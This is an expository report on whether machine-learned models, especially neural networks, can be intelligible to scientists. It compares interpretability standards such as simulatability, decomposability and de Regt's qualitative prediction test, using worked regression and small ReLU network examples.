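# The intelligibility of machine-learned models to scientists, and whether neural networks can attain it

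## What it means to understand a predictive model

In the philosophy of science, intelligibility is the degree to which a group of scientists can grasp how a theory or model behaves and reason with it. Computer scientists usually call much the same property interpretability. The subject has grown with machine learning, because scientists now make predictions with models that no person wrote. A program produces such a model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs match recorded data, and its users often cannot say how the model gets from an input to an output. The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately.

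In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle whose predictions always come true but whose owner has no grasp of how they arise. They denied that it would count as a scientific theory. With a theory, they wrote, "we want to be able to grasp how the predictions are generated", and also to develop a feeling for what the theory implies in a concrete situation (quoted in Chirimuuta 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*).

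In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) considers what we would still lack if an extraterrestrial visitor gave us an oracle that predicts the outcome of any experiment. He argues that we would first have to know which experiments to ask about. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle might predict an explosion on takeoff, but we would still have to work out how to prevent it, and for that we would need to know how the ship was supposed to work. So the oracle would replace laboratories and test flights, but we would need theories as much as before. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we can carry out but does not explain it.

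Part of Deutsch's argument is out of date, because a computer can now run millions of candidate designs through a fast predictor and keep the best. The predictor's owner might well end up with a ship that flies and not know why it does. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider a similar outcome, the discovery of the best material yet for storing energy in batteries. They accept that it could transform the technology, but argue that it would not amount to understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principles in other contexts without a computer. This objection seems to hold up better than Deutsch's, since more searching would not answer it.

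An instrumentalist, who holds that theories are only tools for prediction, will reply that the owner lacks nothing that matters. Deutsch comes closest to agreeing over weather forecasts, where a complete and perfect oracle might almost satisfy us. But real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so it helps to know whether tomorrow's wind comes from a nearby area of high pressure or from a distant hurricane. Something like a weather oracle now exists. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a set of 32 models from 2021 that predicted four variables, such as temperature two metres above the ground, over the whole globe. They were built with almost no weather science, yet did only slightly worse than a leading conventional forecasting model. Later models of this kind have outperformed conventional ones. The owner of an imperfect oracle must also worry about when it will be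 wrong.

### From a fitted line to a network

A statistical model is a formula that predicts one quantity from other measured quantities, the input variables. The formula contains numbers called parameters, and fitting the model means choosing the parameter values that bring its predictions as close as possible to recorded data.

Linear regression is the simplest common case. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through one with records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. An imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to predict a student's grade in mathematics from the grade in Portuguese. She looks for the straight line with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual grades, and gets

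predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. Each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction, so a student with 15.55 should get about 12.77 in mathematics. Both parameters represent something about students, and Laura can attach a margin of error to each. The 95% confidence interval for the slope, for example, runs from 0.63 to 0.91. The line may still describe the students poorly if its assumptions are wrong, such as the assumption that the relation is straight.

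A neural network is a formula too, built from many copies of one small part. That part, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products together with one more parameter, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep. Without a nonlinear function like the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

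### A network small enough to read

Two hidden neurons are enough to build a network that computes the distance between two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

One hidden neuron has weights 1 and −1, the other has −1 and 1, and every bias is zero. The output neuron adds their results, with a weight of 1 on each and no ReLU. For the inputs (3, 1), the first hidden neuron computes 3 − 1 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes 1 − 3 = −2, which the ReLU changes to 0. The output is 2 + 0 = 2.

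| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The sentence "the output grows as the inputs move apart" describes the whole network. Anyone who knows this can see that swapping the inputs, or adding a hundred to both, doesn't change the output.

No linear model can compute the same function. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 3), so a linear model that gives 2 at both must also give 2 at (2, 2), where the right answer is 0. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network computes "one or the other but not both", the function Kang uses in *Deep feedforward networks* to show students what linear models cannot do.

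A person chose the weights of this network, knowing what it should compute. Normally a program finds them by training. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss and moves the weight a little in that direction, a method called gradient descent.

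One training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose that everything in the distance network is right except the output neuron's weight w on the first hidden neuron, which is 0.5 instead of 1. At (3, 1) the network outputs 2w = 1, but the correct answer is 2. The squared error is (2w − 2)² = 1, and its slope with respect to w is 8w − 8 = −4, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error drops to 0.04. Real training repeatedly adjusts all the weights at once in this way.

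A network with low error on its training examples might still fail on others. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, describe the standard check for this on a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Researchers train the network on 60,000 labelled images, then count its mistakes on 10,000 images not used in training.

In the school example, Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the student attributes she has. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about four grade points for the linear model and about three for the network. The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, since the linear model used only one input variable. With the network, Laura can no longer interpret the parameters, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it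 or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

### What there is to understand

The builders of a neural network can inspect every weight. As Chirimuuta points out, the network is therefore not literally a black box, which would show only its inputs and outputs, though people often call it one. Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who list what researchers know about these networks, including every connection and the whole history of training, and conclude: "Yet a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

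Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that how well a network can be understood depends greatly on whether its weights were constructed or trained. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote network weights directly, without training, to play the video game Breakout. Researchers then gave two language models the weights of one network, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Both recovered its strategy and found that the bricks, which the player is meant to knock out, have no effect on its moves. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested many more kinds of problem. The success rate stayed at 100% on constructed weights however hard the problem became, but fell with difficulty on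 trained weights. A reader can recover the plan that constructed weights follow, but training does not guarantee that the weights follow a plan anyone could write down.

Someone who claims to understand a neural network may mean that they understand how it was produced. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow such code in their courses. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording can inspect any of these weights but still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Understanding how a network was trained is therefore different from understanding the trained model, which is much rarer for large networks. The largest now have trillions of weights, according to Buijsman and Durán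 (2024) in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*.

Understanding a model is also different from understanding the world by means of it. Suppose that the two inputs of the distance network are the temperatures at the two ends of a metal rod, and that its output correctly predicts how fast heat flows along the rod, in suitable units. A physicist can understand this network completely and learn from it that the flow grows with the difference in temperature, but can't learn from it why heat flows at all. That requires an account of what happens inside the metal, which the physicist could have without ever having seen the network.

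Räz and Beisbart distinguish understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* it. How far the second requires the first is disputed. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a network whose workings they do not understand, if they have good evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart accept this for weak kinds of understanding but reject it for understanding why something happens. Whether a network itself understands anything is a separate question from what its users understand. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that many networks do understand.

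Who is trying to understand the model also matters. A patient or loan applicant who faces an automated decision mostly wants to know the reasons for it, whereas the model's creator typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) takes this contrast from the philosopher Carlos Zednik. Chirimuuta sets the lay person's problem aside and asks what a maximally well-informed human could comprehend. This report is likewise about expert users and model builders in science, who have the weights, the training code and years of practice in their field. The questions are what more they would need to understand the trained model, why neural networks make that difficult, and how far the proposed remedies can help.

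## Standards for calling a model intelligible

Physicists often say that they understand an equation when they can tell roughly how its solutions will behave without solving it. Chirimuuta recounts that Werner Heisenberg introduced this idea and Richard Feynman endorsed it. Henk de Regt made it into a criterion for scientific theories, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist can see from the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. The physicist needs a formula only to calculate the new pressure.

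For a theory to pass this qualitative prediction test, a group of scientists must be able to predict which way a result will go or under what conditions it will occur. Whether they can depends on their skills, background knowledge and beliefs, so the same theory may pass for one group and fail for another. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), de Regt and Dieks add that whether a theory passes can change over time. Lord Kelvin thought that understanding a subject in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later made this impossible for some subjects.

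As worded, the criterion only makes passing sufficient for intelligibility. Chirimuuta also treats failing as a sign that a model is unintelligible. This goes beyond the criterion's wording but seems reasonable, since it is hard to see how scientists could grasp a model if they can't anticipate anything it will do.

### Four models to judge

Other philosophers and computer scientists have proposed standards that ask for different things, and the differences are easiest to see on particular models. One is a linear regression with three input variables. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Laura, the imaginary researcher with the school records, has fitted

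predicted mathematics grade = 2 + 0.7 × (Portuguese grade) + 0.3 × (weekly hours of study) − 0.1 × (days absent).

A student with 12 in Portuguese, five hours of study and four days of absence gets 2 + 8.4 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 11.5.

A regression of the same form can be much larger. A plant breeder might use one to predict the height of a maize plant from 10,000 genetic markers, with one coefficient for each.

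A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether July rainfall was above 60 millimetres, with a predicted number at the end of each branch. A program builds each tree from a different random sample of the data and averages the trees' predictions. A forest that predicts maize yields from weather and soil measurements might have 500 trees, with ten questions along every branch.

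The last model is the two-input example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which computes the distance between x₁ and x₂.

### Following every step

The most literal way to understand a model is to work through its calculations oneself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can do this in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

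Laura's regression and the two-input example both pass, since a person can work through either within a minute. A breeder who needs ten seconds for each multiplication and addition would take about 28 hours to calculate the large regression's prediction for one plant. Lipton separates the size of a model from the work of running it, and the forest illustrates the difference. It contains more than half a million questions, but one prediction uses only 5,000 of them because an input follows a single branch of each tree. At two seconds per question, that still takes nearly three hours. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The breeder's regression, for example, is less transparent than the two-input network.

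Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, adopts Lipton's definition under the name fathomability. The philosopher Paul Humphreys addressed the same difficulty by defining opacity. In 2004 he described computational processes as opaque when they are "too fast for humans to follow in detail". In 2009 he gave a more general definition, in which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, takes these elements to be the factors that bear on whether a scientist may make claims based on the process. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" both for a property of a system and for the situation of the person facing it. Humphreys's 2009 definition uses the second sense,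 since it defines opacity relative to a person and a time.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. Even a trivial calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Humphreys suggested imagining the process slowed down until a human could examine each step, but for some programs this would take longer than a lifetime. Creel also argues, against Lipton as well, that following one path from an input to an output is not enough, because the only path a person can trace through a program might be one that immediately ends in an error message.

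Another reason not to rely much on simulation is that a person can simulate a model without being able to make qualitative predictions about it, and can make such predictions about a model they can't simulate. In the two-input example, a clerk could work out that (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 2 and never notice that the network computes a distance. Nobody could simulate, in reasonable time, a network that takes ten thousand pairs of numbers and adds up the distances within the pairs. Yet anyone who has read that one-sentence description can predict that moving the members of any pair further apart will raise the output.

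### Knowing the parts, the training and the function

Lipton's decomposability instead requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Laura's regression meets this standard, since 0.3 is the number of points that an extra weekly hour of study adds to the predicted grade. The large regression also meets it if every marker means something to the breeder, though Lipton points out that anonymous or heavily processed inputs disqualify even a linear model. The two-input example meets it because one hidden neuron computes how much x₁ exceeds x₂ and the other computes how much x₂ exceeds x₁. The forest meets the standard less clearly. A reader can understand any one of its questions, but the exact threshold may have no meaning beyond having reduced the error on one random sample.

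Zerilli uses "intelligible" more narrowly than de Regt does, for models that an expert can inspect, though perhaps not all at once. On this account a linear model of any size is intelligible, because only the limits of human attention and memory keep people from seeing its relationships. Zerilli classes simple regressions as both intelligible and fathomable, random forests as intelligible only, and deep networks as neither. Deep networks are merely tractable, meaning that their operations are precise and a computer can carry them out. Every working model is tractable in this sense, so tractability does not distinguish between the four types of model.

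The appeal to linearity doesn't support Zerilli's grade for random forests, because a forest's output stays flat until some input crosses a threshold, and then jumps. Duede repeats the classification and wrongly calls random forests linear. A better reason for Zerilli's grade is that an expert can read each question in a forest separately, which is roughly decomposability again. The two-input example isn't linear either, yet an expert can inspect all of it at a glance.

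Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure instead of the finished model, and requires some guarantee about what training will produce. For linear regression, the error as a function of the coefficients is normally shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so there is one best answer and a program can find it. But if the breeder has records of fewer plants than there are coefficients, many sets of coefficients fit the records equally well, and the procedure needs an extra rule for choosing among them. Two runs of a forest program on the same data will usually grow different trees. No program trained the two-input example, but if one had, other weights would have been equally right, because doubling both weights into a hidden neuron and halving the weight on its output does not change what the network computes. This does not make the distance function any harder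 to understand, so a model can lack algorithmic transparency and still be perfectly clear once it exists.

Creel divides transparency differently, into three kinds of knowledge about a computer program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and data. Creel argues that scientists can have any one of these without the others. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, for instance, knew what two standard cosmology packages were for, but not everything that the code did. When they compared the packages, which should have computed the same function, they found coding errors that nobody had noticed.

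Without run transparency, a physicist may be unable to find out why the heat-flow network from the metal rod gives a wrong prediction. Suppose that the whole rod is at 20 °C, but one of the two thermometers reports in Fahrenheit. The inputs are then 20 and 68, and the network predicts a strong flow of heat where there is none. A physicist who knows the function and has checked every weight will not find the fault there, because it is in the data.

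Chirimuuta applies functional transparency to the mathematical function from inputs to outputs that a trained network has learned, and holds that modellers do not know this function for large networks. Anyone with the weights does know it in one sense, because they could write out the whole network as an enormous formula, so functional transparency must mean more than having a formula. Creel speaks of knowing the "high-level, logical rules" by which a system turns inputs into outputs. "It computes the distance" is such a rule, but a printout of the weights is not.

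### Where the verdicts split

| Standard | Three-variable regression | 10,000-variable regression | Random forest | Two-input example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes, if each variable has a clear meaning | Partly | Yes |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Only with enough data or an extra rule | No unique result | Not applicable: nobody trained it |
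| Functional transparency | Yes | Yes | Only that it averages many trees | Yes |
| Qualitative prediction | Yes | For one variable at a time | Seldom | Yes |

The standards give the most conflicting results for the large regression. It is linear and decomposable, and its rule is simple to state, but nobody can simulate it. Whether it passes the qualitative prediction test depends on the question. The breeder can tell whether one more copy of a certain variant would raise a plant's predicted height, with all else equal, by checking the sign of one coefficient. But real plants differ at thousands of markers, so the difference in their predicted heights is the sum of thousands of small positive and negative terms, and no one can tell its sign without doing the addition.

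In a random forest, even the effect of one variable is hard to work out. More rain in July changes the answers to some questions in some trees, and the new branches may lead to higher or lower yields depending on the soil and the rest of the weather. The forest has no coefficient whose sign gives the direction of the effect. Zerilli's scheme puts long regressions and random forests in the same class, but a scientist who wants to know what happens when one input changes is much better off with the regression.

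Given such disagreements, Lipton advises anyone making a claim about interpretability to specify a definition. The usual claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is fairly safe if interpretability means algorithmic transparency, but it may be false if interpretability means simulatability, as the breeder's regression shows.

### Where qualitative predictions come from

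Chirimuuta compares older, hand-written models of neurons, which pass the qualitative prediction test, with newer networks that fail it, and identifies four sources of intelligibility.

A model is *visualisable*, in Chirimuuta's sense, if it comes with a picture, such as a wiring diagram, that shows how neurons could be connected to produce the responses the model describes. A researcher can follow an excitatory or inhibitory connection through the diagram and see whether it will strengthen or weaken the response. A drawing of an artificial network's layers does not help in this way when the network is used only to find a function, because its connections do not represent anything in the brain.

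*Theoretical articulation* means that the model rests on explicit assumptions about its subject. If a modeller assumes that a visual neuron adds up the light falling on one part of its field, then filling that part with light should produce the strongest response. The modeller can infer from the assumption under what conditions to expect each output.

*Linearity* helps because a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. Another hour of study adds 0.3 to Laura's prediction whether the student is weak or strong. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a change may depend on the starting point, so someone who correctly predicts the effect for one student may be wrong about another.

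*Functional transparency* can make up for this. The two-input example is nonlinear: raising x₁ from 1 to 2 lowers the output when x₂ is 3, but raising x₁ from 3 to 4 increases it when x₂ is 1. Someone who knows that the function is a distance will predict both changes correctly without remembering a rule about x₁.

The breeder's regression has the last two of these advantages but leaves most of the breeder's questions unanswered, so they are not sufficient. The regression lacks theory. If the breeder knew that a few hundred of the markers all affected one growth hormone, the breeder could treat them as a group and predict that a plant with many of the hormone-raising variants will be tall, unless the remaining markers strongly reduce its height. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the related point that people approximate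 the behaviour of interpretable models partly by giving meanings to the models' components. Meaningful parts would then be valuable largely because they let a scientist skip most of the arithmetic.

### Whether intelligibility is subjective

The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as subjective and peripheral to the philosophy of science. If intelligibility is only a feeling of clarity, science has little reason to demand it. But a scientist can feel that a model is clear without being able to predict its behavior. Someone who has seen the two-input example give 2 for (3, 1) and 9 for (10, 1) may feel sure that the output grows with x₁, and so wrongly predict a higher output for (2, 3) than for (1, 3). The ability to make qualitative predictions can be tested by asking the scientist which way the output will go and then running the model.

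De Regt's own wording is sometimes less firm. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), he describes understanding a phenomenon as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave, but defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of a theory that help them build models. Scientists could value a quality, such as elegance, that doesn't help them much. The qualitative prediction test is the safer guide because it doesn't depend on what scientists value.

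Whether a model is interpretable can depend on the person without being a matter of opinion. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) defines interpretability by whether a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone, and concludes that it is subjective and therefore hard to measure. That conclusion does not follow. Whether a reader can translate a text depends on which languages the reader knows, but not on the reader's opinion of their own ability.

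Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes a harmless way in which explanations can depend on context from a radical one. An expert may follow an explanation that a layperson cannot, which is harmless. The dependence would be radical if the person asking also decided what counts as a correct answer. If someone asks which small changes to an input would reverse a model's decision, the answer depends on where the model's decisions change, regardless of who asks. Räz accepts that an explanation must be graspable and so has a psychological side. In science, however, what people can grasp is a matter for the community rather than for individuals, and a community can disagree or be mistaken. The explanation must also be grounded in facts about the model. These requirements can conflict, because the complete history of how a network produced an output would be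 entirely factual but far too long for anyone to grasp.

A reviewer of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that "context" might become a catch-all. If context includes skills, any model might seem able to become intelligible to people who practise with it long enough. Chirimuuta allows that networks may become more intelligible as methods and experience improve, but argues that they will stay less intelligible than the simple models they replaced. Even if modellers could write out a network's equations, these would be nonlinear and have so many terms that modellers could get no sense of what a change would do by looking at them.

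This argument seems right about many networks, but the number of terms alone cannot settle whether a model is intelligible. Someone might train a network with a thousand hidden neurons to compute the distance between two numbers. Its equation would fill pages, but a scientist who discovered what it computes would no longer need the equation. Chirimuuta's conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that the functions in question have no short description, which is plausible for the brain but would need checking case by case.

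Practice also raises a harder problem for de Regt's criterion. Suppose a forecaster has worked with a network for twenty years and can usually guess its output before running it, but has no idea why the guesses are right. The network might count as intelligible to this forecaster if the criterion is read literally. But the guesses come from familiar cases, and the forecaster cannot tell whether they will hold in weather unlike any in those twenty years. In contrast, a physicist who knows that the two-input example computes a distance can predict its output for numbers that nobody has put into it.

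### From physics to statistics

De Regt developed the criterion for physics, where scientists use a theory made up of a few general laws to build models of particular systems. A regression on school records isn't built from such a theory, and it might seem to have no characteristic consequences either, only a list of numbers.

The consequences of many statistical models can be stated in one sentence. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a model with few input variables, each of which always pushes the prediction upwards and none of which alters the effect of another. Raising any variable in such a model will raise the prediction, whatever the values of the rest. The paper proposes searching for accurate models that have few variables, few interactions and few effects that change direction. It adds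 that a model with low counts of these may still be complex. High counts do not always make a model hard to predict either. In the two-input example, both effects change direction and each depends on the other variable, but the word "distance" is enough to describe how the model behaves.

A correct qualitative prediction about a model may be false about the world, and guarding against this matters more in statistics than in textbook physics. Lipton notes that the link between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables such as old age. In a hypothetical population, 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 2% and 4%. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups, but overall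 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people fall ill and only 62 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A regression on vaccination alone has a coefficient of +2.2 percentage points, and including age changes it to −3.5.

Both regressions are easy to understand, and a statistician can say at once how the output of each changes with vaccination. To learn what the vaccine does, the statistician must also know which variables each regression leaves out and how vaccination, age and illness are related.

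### A working standard

Räz is a pluralist about interpretability, holding that there are several kinds of question about a model and several kinds of good answer. In *ML Interpretability* (2022), Räz finds that people gain interpretability in various ways, but that we can state clearly what it consists in for each case. Räz also doubts that it can be formally measured, since understanding a whole function requires the function to be simple and simplicity has no single definition. An engineer looking for a hardware fault needs run transparency, and someone who must certify a training procedure may need algorithmic transparency. For scientists who want to reason with a model, de Regt's test, with one addition, comes closest to the standard they need.

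From here on, a model is intelligible to a group of scientists to the degree that they can make supported qualitative predictions about how its outputs change when its inputs change. "Qualitative" means that they can say which way the outputs change, roughly how much or under what conditions, without running the model or working through its arithmetic. "Supported" means that the predictions are right when someone checks them, and that the scientists can point to something about the model that makes them right. This excludes the forecaster's unexplained guesses, and also a physicist who has never looked at the heat-flow network but predicts its output correctly from a knowledge of heat. That physicist understands rods rather than the network, and would predict its output wrongly wherever it had learned something false about rods.

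A model can be more or less intelligible in this sense, and more so for some questions than others, as the breeder's regression showed. The other standards help achieve this intelligibility. A scientist can check a small model's prediction by simulating it by hand, and meaningful parts help the scientist decide which predictions to make. Knowing the function the model computes helps most, if the function has a description short enough to reason with.

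## Why neural networks are hard to comprehend

People who call a neural network opaque may mean any of several difficulties. The network may have too many parameters to survey, and its inputs may affect the output jointly. Nobody has written down the function it computes, and many different sets of weights compute that same function. Its intermediate quantities may also match no concept that scientists have. In a chapter of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, Beisbart (2026) suggests either using "opaque" for all of these difficulties or reserving it for one problem that explains much of the rest. The broader use seems safer, since a network can present one difficulty without another.

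Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, proposes a way to test such causes. The test adds the suspected property to a model that experts find easy to follow, such as a small decision tree, and checks whether they can still tell by inspection why the model gives its outputs. Of the five properties that Søgaard tries, only size prevents this. A small model stays readable if it uses continuous numbers, is nonlinear or contains variables with no fixed meaning. It also stays readable if it was trained on small batches of examples in random order, although nobody can then say why training ended at those particular weights. Søgaard seems right about size, but a few small calculations suggest that other causes matter too.

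### More parameters than anyone can hold in mind

A network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output has 12,301 parameters. The first hidden layer has 20 × 100 weights and 100 biases, or 2,100 parameters. The second has 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100, and the output neuron has 101. At one parameter per second, a person could read them all in about three and a half hours. At the same rate, a network with a trillion parameters would take about 32,000 years.

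Someone who read through a neural network's parameters would forget nearly all of them. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in its central store. But one item, such as "distance", can stand for a great many neurons, so a large number of parameters prevents understanding only if nobody can group them into a few such items.

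Søgaard's own example is a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive by adding up the evidence from each word separately. A person can see that four positive words outweigh two negative ones, but with thousands on each side would have the same difficulty as the plant breeder with 10,000 genetic markers. The breeder could at least read the effect of any one marker from its coefficient, which is usually not possible for a single input to a neural network.

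### Inputs that act together

Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, as x₁ and x₂ do in the two-input example.

To understand a linear model with 20 inputs, a scientist needs to know only 20 single effects. In a neural network, interactions within any group of two or more inputs might matter too. Twenty inputs form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and there are many more groups of larger sizes. Since each input is either in a group or out of it, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty groups in total, including the 20 that contain a single input.

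The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many interacting variables people can understand at once. They gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions between variables and asked them to complete the accompanying descriptions, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. In a network with 20 inputs, a scientist who ignored every interaction among more than four of them would still have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four to consider.

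These figures are upper limits, because a trained network may use only a few of the possible interactions. Even a large interaction is easy to understand if it follows a simple pattern. For example, a network could compute whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. All 20 inputs interact, since flipping any switch reverses the answer, but one sentence describes the whole function. People in the experiment had no such description to rely on.

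Layers can cause similar trouble even with only one input. Søgaard argues that a chain of ReLUs becomes hard to follow only when it is long, and offers as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is opaque to inspection. A hidden layer might compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), and pass on 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5). As x goes from 0 to 1, this quantity rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second such layer turns the two slopes into four, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers make a zigzag with 1,024 slopes, with only 20 hidden neurons and 61 parameters.

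Anyone who knows how this network was built can describe the overall shape of its output. But to predict whether the output rises or falls at x = 0.3, they must first calculate that 0.3 lies on the 308th slope, which falls. The number of parameters cannot fully explain this difficulty, though Søgaard might count ten layers as large, because the breeder can answer the same sort of question about a regression with 10,000 coefficients by looking at the sign of one coefficient.

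### A function that nobody wrote down

A computer stores the two-input example as nine numbers: 1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The word "distance" is nowhere among them, and a reader has to work it out. This is easy here because a person chose the numbers. Training would more likely produce something like

ReLU(1.03x₁ − 0.98x₂) + ReLU(1.01x₂ − 0.99x₁).

At (3, 1) the network gives 2.11, close to the distance of 2. At (2, 2) and (200, 200), where the distance is 0, it gives 0.14 and 14. The reader must decide whether the network computes a distance with small errors or some other function that resembles a distance when the inputs are small. The reader can't tell from the weights alone whether the discrepancy is a fault of training or reflects something in the data.

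King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes this as a difference between two kinds of scientific language. Mathematics, logic and probability are symbolic and explicit, so a scientist can state what a variable means apart from any particular calculation. In an equation for heat flow, for example, the symbol for the rod's length means the same thing wherever it occurs. A neural network's knowledge is sub-symbolic and implicit. A single concept may be spread over many parameters, each of which may also contribute to many other concepts. Duede observes that nobody can, in general, translate a trained network into statements about the system it models.

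The contrast is not absolute, as King acknowledges. Designers can build a known symmetry into a network, for example by ensuring that the energy it predicts for a molecule stays the same when the molecule is rotated. A chemist who knows this can make a correct qualitative prediction without reading any weights. Trained networks may also contain symbolic structure that nobody put there. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding it in a wide range of models, though it rejects the conclusion that a network must implement a symbol system to succeed. If such structure exists, some of what a network has learned may be easier to state than one would expect from its weights.

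### Many weight settings for one function

Recognising a function by its weights is also hard because different sets of weights can compute the same function. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) cites Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 observation that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. The next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of n neurons therefore has n! equivalent orderings, which is two for the two-input example, 3,628,800 for ten neurons and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred.

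ReLU neurons also allow the rescaling mentioned earlier, in which doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weight on its output changes nothing. Any positive number c will do in place of 2, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). In the two-input example, this gives

(1/c) × ReLU(cx₁ − cx₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is the same function for every positive c. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor for each hidden neuron, and notes that the trick fails for some other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

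| Change to the two-input example | First neuron: weights in; weight out | Second neuron: weights in; weight out | Hidden values at (3, 1) | Output at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1; 1 | −1, 1; 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1; 1 | 1, −1; 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| First neuron scaled by 10 | 10, −10; 0.1 | −1, 1; 1 | 20 and 0 | 2 |
| Swapped, then scaled by 5 and 4 | −5, 5; 0.2 | 4, −4; 0.25 | 0 and 8 | 2 |

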